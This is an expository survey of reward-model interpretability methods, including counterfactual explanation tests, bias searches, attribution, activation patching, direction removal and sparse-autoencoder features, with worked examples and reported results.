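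GPT-4o wrote explanations for 4,825 pairs of responses, and a smaller language model, the explainer, was trained to produce similar ones. The explainer then generated several candidate explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and each candidate went through a two-part test. A rewriter added the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward, and removed it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its reward. Candidates that passed both parts became examples of good explanations, and an equal number that failed at least one part became examples of bad ones. A further round of training, using direct preference optimisation, made the explainer more likely to produce good explanations than bad ones.

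He and colleagues evaluated the result on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. These are the results for FsfairX, with a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters as the explainer:

| Source of the explanations | Passed adding | Passed removing | Passed both | Preference prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 27.44% | 28.33% | 21.05% | 74.47% |
| GPT-4o | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% | 74.56% |
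| Explainer after imitation only | 45.00% | 42.46% | 32.33% | 73.56% |
| Explainer after training on test results | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% | 91.56% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helped, since an explainer trained only by imitation did slightly worse than GPT-4o. But more than half of the best explainer's proposals still failed. The standard is also low, because a change of any size in the right direction counts as a pass. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of all candidates would pass both parts. Contrastive explanations do worse than that, perhaps because a bare attribute such as "clarity" often does not indicate which response has more of it. A language model rated how well each set of explanations described the direction of the difference, and gave the contrastive explanations 0.49 out of 2 and the trained explainer's 1.67.

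The two-way test catches some side effects of rewriting. If a rewriter fixes typos in every edit and this raises the score each time, an explanation with no real effect would pass when the feature is added but fail when it is removed, because the score should then fall. But if the rewriter makes responses longer when it adds confidence and shorter when it removes it, neither this test nor double rewriting can separate the effect of length from that of confidence.

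One of the paper's examples shows that an edit can change more than the proposed cause. The question was "Why can cattle fly?", and the proposed cause was answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response was muddled and mentioned cattle's wings. The rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. That edit made the response more direct, but it also added a clear correct answer, which the original lacked. In the higher-scoring response, the rewriter moved the correct answer to the end and kept nearly all of the content, and the reward fell from 7.06 to 5.75. The drop of 1.31 is much better evidence about directness than the rise of 2.73.

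### Why predicting a preference is easier than naming its cause

The 91.56% in the last column measures how often a second language model, the judge, can use an explanation to identify the response that FsfairX preferred. The judge receives the prompt, the two responses in random order and one explanation. It decides which response should score higher if the explanation were the only criterion, or declares a tie. The explanation counts as correct if the judge picks the response that the reward model preferred. The explainer had already seen which response won, so it only has to describe some real difference between the two responses and present it as favoring the winner. A high score therefore does not show that the explanations account for nearly all of FsfairX's preferences.

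Most pairs of responses differ in many ways, and perhaps only a few of the differences affect the score. In our invented pair, the explanation "The reward model favours longer city names" would lead the judge to choose Canberra over Sydney, which would count as a correct prediction. Replacing "Sydney" with "Melbourne", which is longer than "Canberra", would test whether length matters, and the score would probably not rise. In the FsfairX results, the gap between 91.56% and 48.44% means that at least four in ten explanations led the judge to the right response but failed the test of cause. Some of those may have failed because the rewriter made a poor edit. The judge applies each explanation only to the pair it came from, so the measure also does not show whether an explanation predicts preferences on new pairs, which would be a harder and more useful test.

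The same explanations can help repair a reward model. He and colleagues looked for cases where the reward model disagreed with human judges and an explanation had passed both parts of the test. In one reward model, they found six suspected biases, including padding, polished vocabulary, repeating the user's own details and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They inserted such features into responses that people had rejected, checked that the preferred response was still better, and trained the reward model to keep ranking it higher. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

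On RewardHackBench, a test of whether superficial tricks fool a reward model, FsfairX rose from 70.22 to 77.84 with the targeted data. Ordinary data alone took it to 74.77, so about 60% of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the biases. The targeted data mattered more on a second benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, where it raised FsfairX from 62.59 to 70.41, while ordinary data raised it to 65.13. A small Skywork model, which started from a higher score, gained only one point on RewardHackBench, 0.4 more than with ordinary data, and became slightly worse at resisting flattery. General ability changed by less than two points in all three reward models tested.

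### Searching for biases without a list

He and colleagues start from a pair of responses and ask what separates them. Wang and colleagues instead looked for faults that recur across a whole topic. They sampled responses from several language models to prompts on 20 topics and showed a language model the responses with their rewards. They asked it for attributes that were more common in the high-scoring ones, without mentioning that they were looking for biases. Rewriters then added and removed each attribute. An attribute A counted as a bias if

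$$R(A) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad J(A) < 0.5,$$

where R(A) is the average change in reward when A is present, and J(A) is how often another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version with A. The search kept the most promising attributes, asked for variations on them and tested again. Seventeen candidates from seven topics reached the final test on unseen prompts, and ten passed with rewriters from three different companies.

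The oddest preference was for three spaces between words in answers about politics. One sampled response contained a typo, so the search first tried "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward by 0.40. Doubled words lowered it by 0.76. Extra spacing between words raised it by 0.91 and triple spaces by 0.41, although the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. A more worrying result is that when users asked about plausible events that had never happened, adding invented details raised the reward by 2.52, while the judge preferred those responses about 16% of the time.

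Whether an attribute counts as a bias depends partly on the judge. Wang and colleagues also checked the candidates by hand, but the ten include suggesting a mental health professional to a user distressed by their belief in a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider good advice. The search probably misses some biases too. In a trial with planted biases, the first step found an attribute most reliably when some of the sampled responses had it and others did not, so rare attributes are easy to miss. As with the ungrammatical strings in the previous section, a high score for triple spaces may have little effect on what a chat model writes.

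Triple spacing is still a useful case because adding spaces leaves every word in place, which leaves little room for side effects. The evidence that spacing itself raises the score is about as good as this method can provide, but it doesn't show how the network turns the spaces into a higher score. The network may process them as extra length, they may resemble the aligned columns of a table, or they may disturb some computation that would otherwise have lowered the score. Further rewrites, such as adding length in other ways, could make some of these possibilities less likely, but each would supply only another pair of texts and their scores. In the Canberra and Sydney example, careful rewriting could establish that the truth of the sentence raises its reward and that the familiarity of the city's name does not. It still wouldn't show where in the network the capital is retrieved, or whether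 a stored fact is involved at all. Researchers have to measure and change the activations to find that out.

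## Tracing a reward score through the network

The last step of a reward model's calculation is a good place to start examining the network because it is simple enough to decompose exactly.

### Splitting the score into contributions

A reward model of the Skywork type scores a response as r = w·h + b, the reward direction times the final residual stream plus a constant. The stream h is the sum of the embedding e, a vector that the network looks up for the last token itself, and the outputs that each of the L layers adds through its attention part, a, and its MLP, m:

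$$h = e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (a_\ell + m_\ell).$$

Substituting this sum into the formula for r and multiplying out gives

$$r = w \cdot e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell) + b.$$

Each term in the sum is one component's direct contribution to the score, and attribution means calculating all of them. A model with 32 layers has 64 such components, plus the embedding. The reward gap between two responses is the sum of the differences in each component's contribution, since b cancels. Suppose the MLP in layer 18 of our invented model contributes 0.3 on the Canberra sentence and −0.1 on the Sydney sentence. It then directly accounts for 0.4 of the gap of 2. If both sentences end in a full stop, the embedding at the last position is the same for both and contributes nothing to the gap.

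These formulas leave out one step in Llama-based models, which divide the final stream by S, the root mean square of its entries, and multiply each entry by a learned constant before applying w. We can merge the constants into w because they are the same for every input. S varies between inputs, but we know it once the network has processed a response, so dividing every contribution by S makes the split exact again.

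If we remove a component, however, S changes and rescales all the other contributions. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the effect for language models, and the same algebra applies to a reward. If b is zero, removing a component that contributes d changes the score by

$$\Delta r = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) r - \frac{S}{S'}\, d,$$

where S′ is the value of S without that component. Suppose that 0.5 of the Canberra sentence's score of 3.1 comes from one MLP, and that removing its output shrinks S from 10 to 9.5. The remaining 2.6 becomes 2.74, so the score falls by 0.36 instead of 0.5.

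### The reward lens and attribution in two models

The reward lens applies the reward direction to the stream after each layer, calculating w·h + b for both responses and taking the difference as a running estimate of the reward gap. Nadaf adapted it from the logit lens, which does the same with a language model's vocabulary. Nadaf defined the depth of a preference as the first layer at which the running gap reaches half its final value. The library leaves out the division by S at intermediate layers, but Nadaf reports that including it makes little difference to the depths.

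The study applied the lens to about 695 pairs of RewardBench responses in each of two models, Skywork and ArmoRM. There were 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. In Skywork, the preference formed about 90% of the way through the network, around layer 29 of 32, for all four qualities. In ArmoRM it formed earlier, between 64% and 78% of the way through on average, and the depth varied much more from pair to pair.

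The lens can detect a preference only once it lies along w. In our invented model, layer 18 might establish that Canberra matches the stored capital but write the result in a direction unrelated to w, and layer 29 might then convert it into reward. The lens would place the preference at layer 29, although the network had made the comparison eleven layers earlier. The ArmoRM figures need more caution because ArmoRM combines its nineteen objectives with prompt-dependent weights, while the lens uses a plain average of the nineteen directions and so doesn't follow the model's actual score. Nadaf attributes the earlier and more variable depths to ArmoRM's architecture, but this approximation could also have produced them.

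Attribution also assigned large contributions to the end of the network. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. In one Skywork pair about helpfulness, the last three MLPs contributed 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. The position of these MLPs may partly explain this result. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), a study of language models, notes that direct attribution becomes less reliable further from the output, because earlier components have much of their effect through later ones.

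The largest contributors in Skywork were also nearly the same for every quality. The overlap between the top-ten lists averaged 0.88, where 1 means identical lists, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 in ArmoRM. Listing the same few MLPs for a safety question and a factual one doesn't explain why Canberra in particular outscores Sydney. Rarer kinds of preference might still use other parts of the network, as *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) hypothesises, but testing four broad categories would not reveal those parts.

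### Replacing a component's output

Attribution misses everything that a component does through later components. Activation patching includes it, because the rest of the network runs again after the change. There are three common forms:

- Noising runs the network on the preferred response and replaces one component's output with its output on the other response. If the score of the Canberra sentence falls when an MLP receives its output from the Sydney sentence, the original output was necessary for that score.
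- Denoising runs the network on the Sydney sentence and inserts an output from the Canberra sentence. If the score rises to 3.1, that output alone was sufficient to produce the preference.
- Zeroing replaces the output with zeros. It needs no second response, but a component may never produce anything close to zero in normal use.

Dividing the change in score by the reward gap makes results easier to compare, since a value of 1 then means that the patch removed the whole preference or, in denoising, created it.

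A network with three components, A, B and C, which run in that order, shows how much the results of attribution and patching can differ. On the preferred response, A adds 0.1 to the reward and writes a hidden signal, s = 1, which doesn't affect the reward directly. B reads s and adds 2s, which is 2. C adds 2s minus whatever B added, which is 0. The score is therefore 2.1. On the other response, all three components write nothing and the score is 0.

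Attribution gives A 0.1, B 2 and C 0. Patching A by noising removes both its contribution and the signal, so B and C also write 0 and the score falls by 2.1. Patching B the same way makes C write 2 − 0 = 2, so the score stays at 2.1. Denoising gives the same ranking as noising. Inserting A's outputs into the other response sets s to 1 and raises the score from 0 to 2.1, but inserting B's output of 2 makes C write −2, so the score stays at 0.

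| Component | Attribution | Fall in score (noising) | Rise in score (denoising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C together | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Attribution ranks B far above A, whereas patching ranks it far below. The last row shows that B and C together account for 2 of the 2.1, which one-at-a-time patching misses because patching either one alone has no effect.

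The disagreement has two separate causes, which we can see by deleting C from the network. Patching B then lowers the score by 2, as we would expect from its attribution, but patching A still lowers it by 2.1. A's attribution is therefore small because A affects the score mainly through B, not because of compensation. Rushing and Nanda point out that the two measures must agree when nothing later in the network depends on the component.

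### Testing the result for Skywork and ArmoRM

Nadaf found an average rank correlation between contribution and patch effect of −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. Each average covers three pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, with all 64 components patched using noising. In Skywork, the correlations were −0.445 for helpfulness, −0.255 for correctness and −0.067 for safety. In ArmoRM, they were −0.282, +0.125 and +0.075. Patching every component takes about half an hour per pair, compared with ten seconds for attribution, which probably explains why the study patched so few pairs.

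Three of the six correlations are statistically significant, and all three are negative. But the significance test treats the 64 components of one network as independent observations, and it can't measure how much the correlation would vary across other pairs. The result also depends on the choice of statistic. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the Pearson correlation, which is more sensitive to extreme values, was +0.42. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its text reports three negative correlations where its table shows four.

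In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the largest patch effects came from the start of the network. The first MLP had an effect of 30.31, the second 11.53 and the first attention component 6.09. The late MLPs that dominated attribution had effects near zero. Nadaf argues that parallel paths can compensate for the loss of a late MLP, but nothing can compensate for the loss of an early layer.

Patching an early layer, however, may do little more than change the text. The first MLP works on vectors that still mostly represent individual tokens, so replacing its outputs at every position feeds much of the other response into the rest of the network. A large effect then shows only that the score depends on the words. The original embeddings also stay in the residual stream, so the later layers receive a mixture of the two texts. Swapping one whole response for the other would change the score by exactly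 the reward gap, which averaged 6.4 for helpfulness pairs. A patch that changes it by 30.31 has probably put the network into a state that neither response would produce.

The way the library handles responses of different lengths raises a more serious doubt. It matches tokens by position, replacing the output at each token with the output at the same position in the other response, until the shorter response ends. Suppose the preferred response is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the other is "It's Sydney", and each word is one token. Noising changes the outputs at "The" and "capital" but not at the other four words. The model computes the score from the stream at "Canberra", where the last MLP's output is unchanged. Because no later layer can carry the changes from "The" and "capital" to "Canberra", patching the last MLP has no effect, however much it contributes to the score.

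This may be what happened in Skywork's helpfulness pair. Attribution gave the last MLP 5.60. Only the final rescaling comes after it, so no later component could have compensated, and replacing its output at the last token should have changed the score by roughly that amount. We would expect an effect near zero if the less preferred response was shorter and the last token kept its original output. Nadaf does not report the lengths, so this is only a guess. If it is right, the procedure would favour early layers whatever the network was doing, because a change in a later layer has fewer attention steps left to carry it to the last position.

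The three-component network proves that a direct contribution and a causal effect can disagree completely, so the warning against reading attribution as cause is sound. But the six correlations are weak evidence of how much the two disagree in real reward models. A better test would patch many equal-length pairs that differ in one word, like the Canberra and Sydney sentences. It would report effects as fractions of the gap and separate the first few layers from the rest.

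### Compensation in language models

Language models provide stronger evidence of compensation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes removing one layer's output at a time on 1,209 prompts about facts, then adding up the resulting changes in the direct contributions of all later layers. Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads, which make up the attention part of a layer, while models read a million tokens of ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the output by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. In our small network, removing B produces a self-repair of 2.

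On average, later parts of the models compensated for the loss of many heads, but rarely in full. This compensation, called self-repair, varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Some of it came from the rescaling by S. For the tokens on which one head mattered most, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text shrank S in about 91% of cases, and zeroing the output shrank S every time. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair and conclude that it is unlikely to have a single explanation.

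Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. They gave four language models true and false statements that differed in a single detail and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their normal activation to the activation they had on the opposite statement, and measured how much later directions in the network contributed at each step. For a later direction r, the contribution followed a straight line:

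$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Here λ is 1 at the normal activation, −1 at the opposite statement's activation and 0 halfway between them, and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The paper calls the directions with negative slopes counterweights because they already oppose the main neurons in the undamaged model. Weakening the main neurons also weakens this opposition, which looks like a repair from outside.

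Component C works in the same way. It always subtracts B's output, even when nobody has touched the network, rather than detecting damage and switching on. On a normal run, the subtraction cancels the 2s that C also writes, so C's net output is 0. C's net output is 1 if we set B's output to 1 instead of 2, and 2 if we set B's output to 0.

This account is simpler than Rushing and Nanda's, but it rests on narrower tests. Ahmad and colleagues took all 81 directions from true-or-false questions and selected them for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsehood. On a second task, in which the small language model GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right person's name, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same law, all as counterweights. The noisy results came from all kinds of text. The straight line also held only between the two natural activations. Both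 studies used language models, so compensation is likely in reward models built from language models, but neither study shows that it happens in Skywork.

### Activations that no text would produce

A patched network combines activations from two inputs, and that combination may never occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce such points unless the normal activations fill a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common kinds of intervention on real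 language models moved activations away from their normal distribution.

This is harmless if the later layers ignore the directions in which the activation has moved, but it can also make an intervention succeed for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues show this with a small network that has three hidden units and labels an input as class A when any of them is active. On ordinary inputs, the first or second unit is active for class A, and no unit is active for class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to two class B inputs changed both labels to A. For one of those inputs, however, the whole effect came from the third unit, which is inactive on every ordinary input. That label change is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

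Nadaf includes a check for this problem in the library, but the six correlations come from the ordinary patching tool. The check measures how far a patched activation lies from the centre of the normal ones, allowing for how much they usually vary in each direction, and flags any distance above 2. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the formula as written gives an ordinary activation a distance of about 64 (the square root of 4,096), so the check would flag nearly everything. It also classes a flagged patch as harmful if its effect exceeds a tenth of the reward gap, which would cast doubt on the components that matter most. Grant and colleagues say they have no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones, because the answer depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

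### Removing a property from the score

Compensation can't occur if researchers intervene after the last layer. Fein and colleagues did this with five reward models. To find a direction for length, they averaged the final streams of long answers and of short ones, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. They then removed that direction, p, from the stream of each new response:

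$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\, p.$$

In a model that scores with w·h + b, removing the unit direction p from the final residual stream h changes the score by exactly −(p·h)(w·p). No later layer processes the stream, so removing the direction subtracts the contribution attributed to it.

The same algebra weakens a result from the first section, where Nadaf added an "agreement" direction to Skywork's stream and the reward rose by about one unit for each unit added. By default, the library works at the final layer, where adding a vector v must change the score by w·v. For each of the six concepts Nadaf tested, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between the concept's direction and w, as this formula predicts. The linear change in reward therefore follows from how the last layer computes the score, and doesn't show that earlier layers use a concept of agreement.

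Fein and colleagues' experiments with removing directions are more informative, because they tested whether each direction carried over to new text. They found the length direction using maths answers, then removed it while the models scored the varied responses in RewardBench 2. In the DeBERTa model, which favours long responses, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. So in the DeBERTa model at least, one direction accounts for most of the preference for length, although the experiment doesn't show how earlier layers compute it.

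Agreement with the user was harder to remove. The researchers took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. The direction seems to combine deference to mistaken users with information that the models need for correct judgements.

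In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) studied individual neurons instead. In FsfairX and a smaller reward model, GRM, they looked for neurons whose activation at the last token rose or fell with response length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt. Most of these neurons were in the early layers. Many of those that tracked length were in the part of attention that determines which earlier tokens the last position draws on, which makes sense because length is a property of the whole response.

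The researchers then fixed these neurons at their median activations, so that they no longer varied with the response. These made up 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and fewer than 0.1% in FsfairX. On pairs where the better response was the shorter one, FsfairX's accuracy rose only from 77.93% to 78.02%. Subtracting a penalty for length from the score raised it to 85.12%, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the better response was longer. On the hardest part of another benchmark, fixing the neurons raised GRM's accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered FsfairX's by 0.8. Perhaps other neurons carry the same information about length, or the researchers changed too few neurons, or many of the selected neurons may vary with length without contributing to the preference for it.

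## Breaking a reward into sparse features

A score is hard to explain in terms of individual neurons, because a network often uses one neuron for several unrelated concepts and spreads one concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to describe each of the first network's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned list, called a dictionary. If the features correspond to things people can recognise, such as an apology or a wrong date, we can split a reward into an amount for each feature.

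### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first part of the autoencoder, the encoder, reads the residual stream h at one token and gives every feature an activation, which is zero when the feature is absent. The second part, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results to approximate the original vector. In a common version called TopK,

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W(h - c)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + c.$$

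Here z_i is the activation of feature i and d_i is its direction, which has length 1. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Other versions keep activations sparse with a threshold or a penalty on their total size. Training adjusts the matrix W, the vector c and the directions d_i to minimise the squared length of the reconstruction error, ε = h − ĥ.

Suppose a stream holds only two numbers, (3.1, 3.9), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let c be zero, and let the encoder measure how far the stream extends along each direction, which gives 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. With K set to 1, the encoder keeps only the largest activation, and the decoder returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98). The error has length 0.14. The third direction lets the autoencoder describe two numbers with one, which is why dictionaries usually contain more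 directions than the stream has entries. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used 16 features for every number in the stream. A stream of 4,096 numbers would therefore have 65,536 features, and the paper's settings allow 192 of them to be active at once.

Training gives each feature a direction but no label. To label a feature, researchers collect texts that activate it strongly and ask a language model what the texts have in common. The label is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by asking another model to predict, from the label alone, which new texts will activate the feature.

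### The reward as a sum of features

Substituting h = Σ z_i d_i + c + ε into the formula for the score, r = w·h + b, gives

$$r = \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot c + b + w \cdot \varepsilon.$$

Nadaf calls w·d_i the feature's reward alignment. It depends only on the weights, so researchers can rank a whole dictionary by alignment without running the network on any text. The constants cancel in the gap between responses A and B:

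$$r_A - r_B = \sum_i \Delta z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot \Delta\varepsilon,$$

where Δ means the value for A minus the value for B. In a Llama-based model, w·c cancels only if the autoencoder works on the stream after the final rescaling.

Suppose only two features differ in activation between the Canberra and Sydney sentences. One, labelled "states the correct capital", is 3 higher on the Canberra sentence and has an alignment of 0.5, so it contributes 1.5 to the gap. The other, labelled "long answer", is 1 lower and has an alignment of 0.2, so it contributes −0.2. Together they account for 1.3 of the 2-point gap. The remaining 0.7, or 35%, comes from the reconstruction error, which has no label. The second label also looks wrong. The two sentences have the same number of words and "Canberra" is the longer name, so a length feature should not be lower on the Canberra sentence.

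Even an accurate reconstruction can leave much of the score unexplained. Training penalises errors in every direction equally, but only errors along the reward direction affect the score. In the two-number example, the error makes up less than 0.1% of the stream's squared length. But if the reward direction were (0.8, −0.6), it would be at right angles to the active feature's direction, (0.6, 0.8), so the feature would contribute nothing to the score. The entire score of 0.14 would come from the error.

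The formula also applies only to the final stream. For an autoencoder trained on an earlier layer, w·d_i gives a feature's direct contribution but, like component attribution, omits its effects through later layers.

### Safety features in an existing reward model

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, looked for features related to safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons from two safety datasets, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on the stream three-quarters of the way through the network. For each feature, they added up its activations on the preferred responses (a⁺) and on the rejected ones (a⁻), and calculated

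$$s_i = \frac{a_i^+ - a_i^-}{a_i^+ + a_i^- + C}.$$

C, the average of a⁺ + a⁻ over all features, stops features that are almost never active from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the highest-ranked features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received a 5. On a random sample of 100 features, human raters gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time.

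To test the 32 features, Li and colleagues changed the training data. They ranked the comparisons by how strongly these features separated the preferred response from the rejected one, reversed the recorded preference in the top-ranked comparisons, and trained new reward models. These are the RewardBench scores for the smaller model when they reversed 5% of the comparisons:

| How the comparisons were chosen | Safety | Chat |
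|---|---|---|
| None reversed | 92.30 | 89.39 |
| At random | 92.84 | 84.08 |
| By reward gap | 77.70 | 57.54 |
| By the 32 features | 71.76 | 91.34 |

Reversing only 0.5% of the comparisons, about 500, lowered the safety score to 83.11. The features could also be used to improve the data. Removing the lowest-ranked 4% of comparisons raised the safety score to 94.20, compared with 92.97 for removing 4% at random.

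These effects on safety are large and come with little damage to chat performance, so the features clearly identify comparisons from which a reward model learns about safety. But the experiment doesn't show that the original reward model uses the features to compute its score. The method doesn't use the reward direction, and the researchers changed the training data for new models but didn't change any feature inside the original. They also didn't compare the features with an ordinary classifier for harmful text, which might have picked out many of the same comparisons.

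In SAFER, Li and colleagues change the training data and leave direct changes to the features for future work. *SteerRM* (2026) changes features related to formatting directly. It generates pairs of responses that differ in format or style, finds the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses those features while an existing reward model scores new text.

Any method that finds features by contrasting good responses with bad ones can also pick up other differences between the two groups. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compared 1,000 high-reward pieces of machine-written reasoning with 1,000 low-reward ones. The high-reward pieces were longer, so a feature that is more active on them could represent length, or having finished the problem, rather than the quality of the reasoning.

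### Building the score out of features

Zhang and colleagues avoided the reconstruction error by changing the reward model itself. They cut a Llama model in half, discarded the upper layers and attached the encoder of a trained autoencoder at the cut. The new model, called SARM, computes its score from the feature activations at the last token:

$$r = \sum_i z_i\, v_i.$$

Each v_i is a weight learned from comparisons. The encoder stays fixed during this training, but the layers below it change. SARM has no decoder, so it never reconstructs the stream and has no error term. Anything in the stream that the features don't capture cannot affect the score.

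This design didn't reduce accuracy, at least in the larger version. On RewardBench 2, the SARM built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for Skywork and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Two versions built from a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 62.5 and 64.2. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the larger model's encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so training the dictionary first helps. But the model with the random layer still beat ArmoRM, which scored 66.5, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a model's features mean anything.

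Some weights in SARM have the signs we would hope for. A feature labelled as calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one labelled as derogatory and offensive has −0.00083. Zhang and colleagues also multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Rewards for the preferred answers to safety questions rose, while rewards for all other responses barely changed. The rise follows from the formula, since multiplying the weight v_i by m changes the score by exactly (m − 1)v_i z_i. The small size of the other changes is more informative, because it means this feature is rarely strongly active on other kinds of response.

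*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also builds a score from a dictionary, but its last step is harder to interpret. It leaves the language model unchanged and uses a public autoencoder for one of the model's layers. It selects the 128 features whose activation frequency is most skewed towards preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. It then measures how far the stream extends along each of these 256 directions and feeds the measurements to a small neural network, which produces the score. The network has 512 hidden units and can combine its inputs in ways that a list of feature weights cannot describe. The stream can also extend along a feature's direction when the autoencoder has set that feature's activation to zero, so a label based on activations may not describe the measurement that SparseRM uses.

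Liu and colleagues tried several inputs to the small network, using Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of preferences each version predicted correctly on three datasets:

| Input | General safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Directions of the chosen features | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
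| Whole residual stream | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The chosen directions did better than random ones by less than three points, so most of SparseRM's accuracy doesn't depend on having found the right features. Random directions do well because 256 random measurements preserve a good deal of the information in a vector.

### Features in the preference data

Researchers can also apply a sparse autoencoder to the comparisons themselves. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used a separate model to turn each response into an embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of a text. They subtracted one response's embedding from the other's and trained an autoencoder on the differences. It had 32 features, and on average four were active for each pair. They then estimated how each feature relates to people's choices:

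$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_i z_i + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where ℓ is the difference in word count, σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. A positive β means that people tended to choose the response with more of the feature, after allowing for length.

Preferences often conflicted across the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues studied. Jokes and an informal tone helped a response on Reddit but hurt it in two datasets of conversations with chatbots. On LMArena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, though many of the refusals were appropriate because the requests were harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. Training a reward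 model on the changed data raised its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%.

Across the datasets, the features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reward models trained on the same data reached 0.766. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

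This method explains the preference data, but a reward model may learn something different from that data. In one dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on these comparisons might learn to penalise irrelevant material or to penalise any mention of sustainability, and we can't tell which from the features. The features also couldn't explain why Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models differ after training on the same comparisons.

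The method also can't address the Canberra example. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Critics object that a short list of features leaves out information. The average losses in these studies are modest. SparseRM did about two percentage points worse when given activations instead of the chosen directions, and Movva and colleagues' features kept 84% of the embeddings' improvement over guessing. But an average can hide the complete loss of something rare. A dictionary has room for only so many features, and very little text depends on which city is Australia's capital, so we expect facts like this to be among the first to end up in the reconstruction error.

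Labels are a more serious weakness, because they are usually based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Movva and colleagues had a language model write five candidate labels for each feature, each based on five pairs of responses from the top 5% of the feature's activations. Another model then used each label to judge which response had more of the feature in 300 other pairs, chosen from all those where the feature was active to any degree. Even for the best of the five labels, the correlation between these judgements and the actual activations averaged 0.33. About 20 of the 32 labels per dataset passed a test of statistical significance, and the researchers discarded the rest. The test is lenient, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass with 300 pairs.

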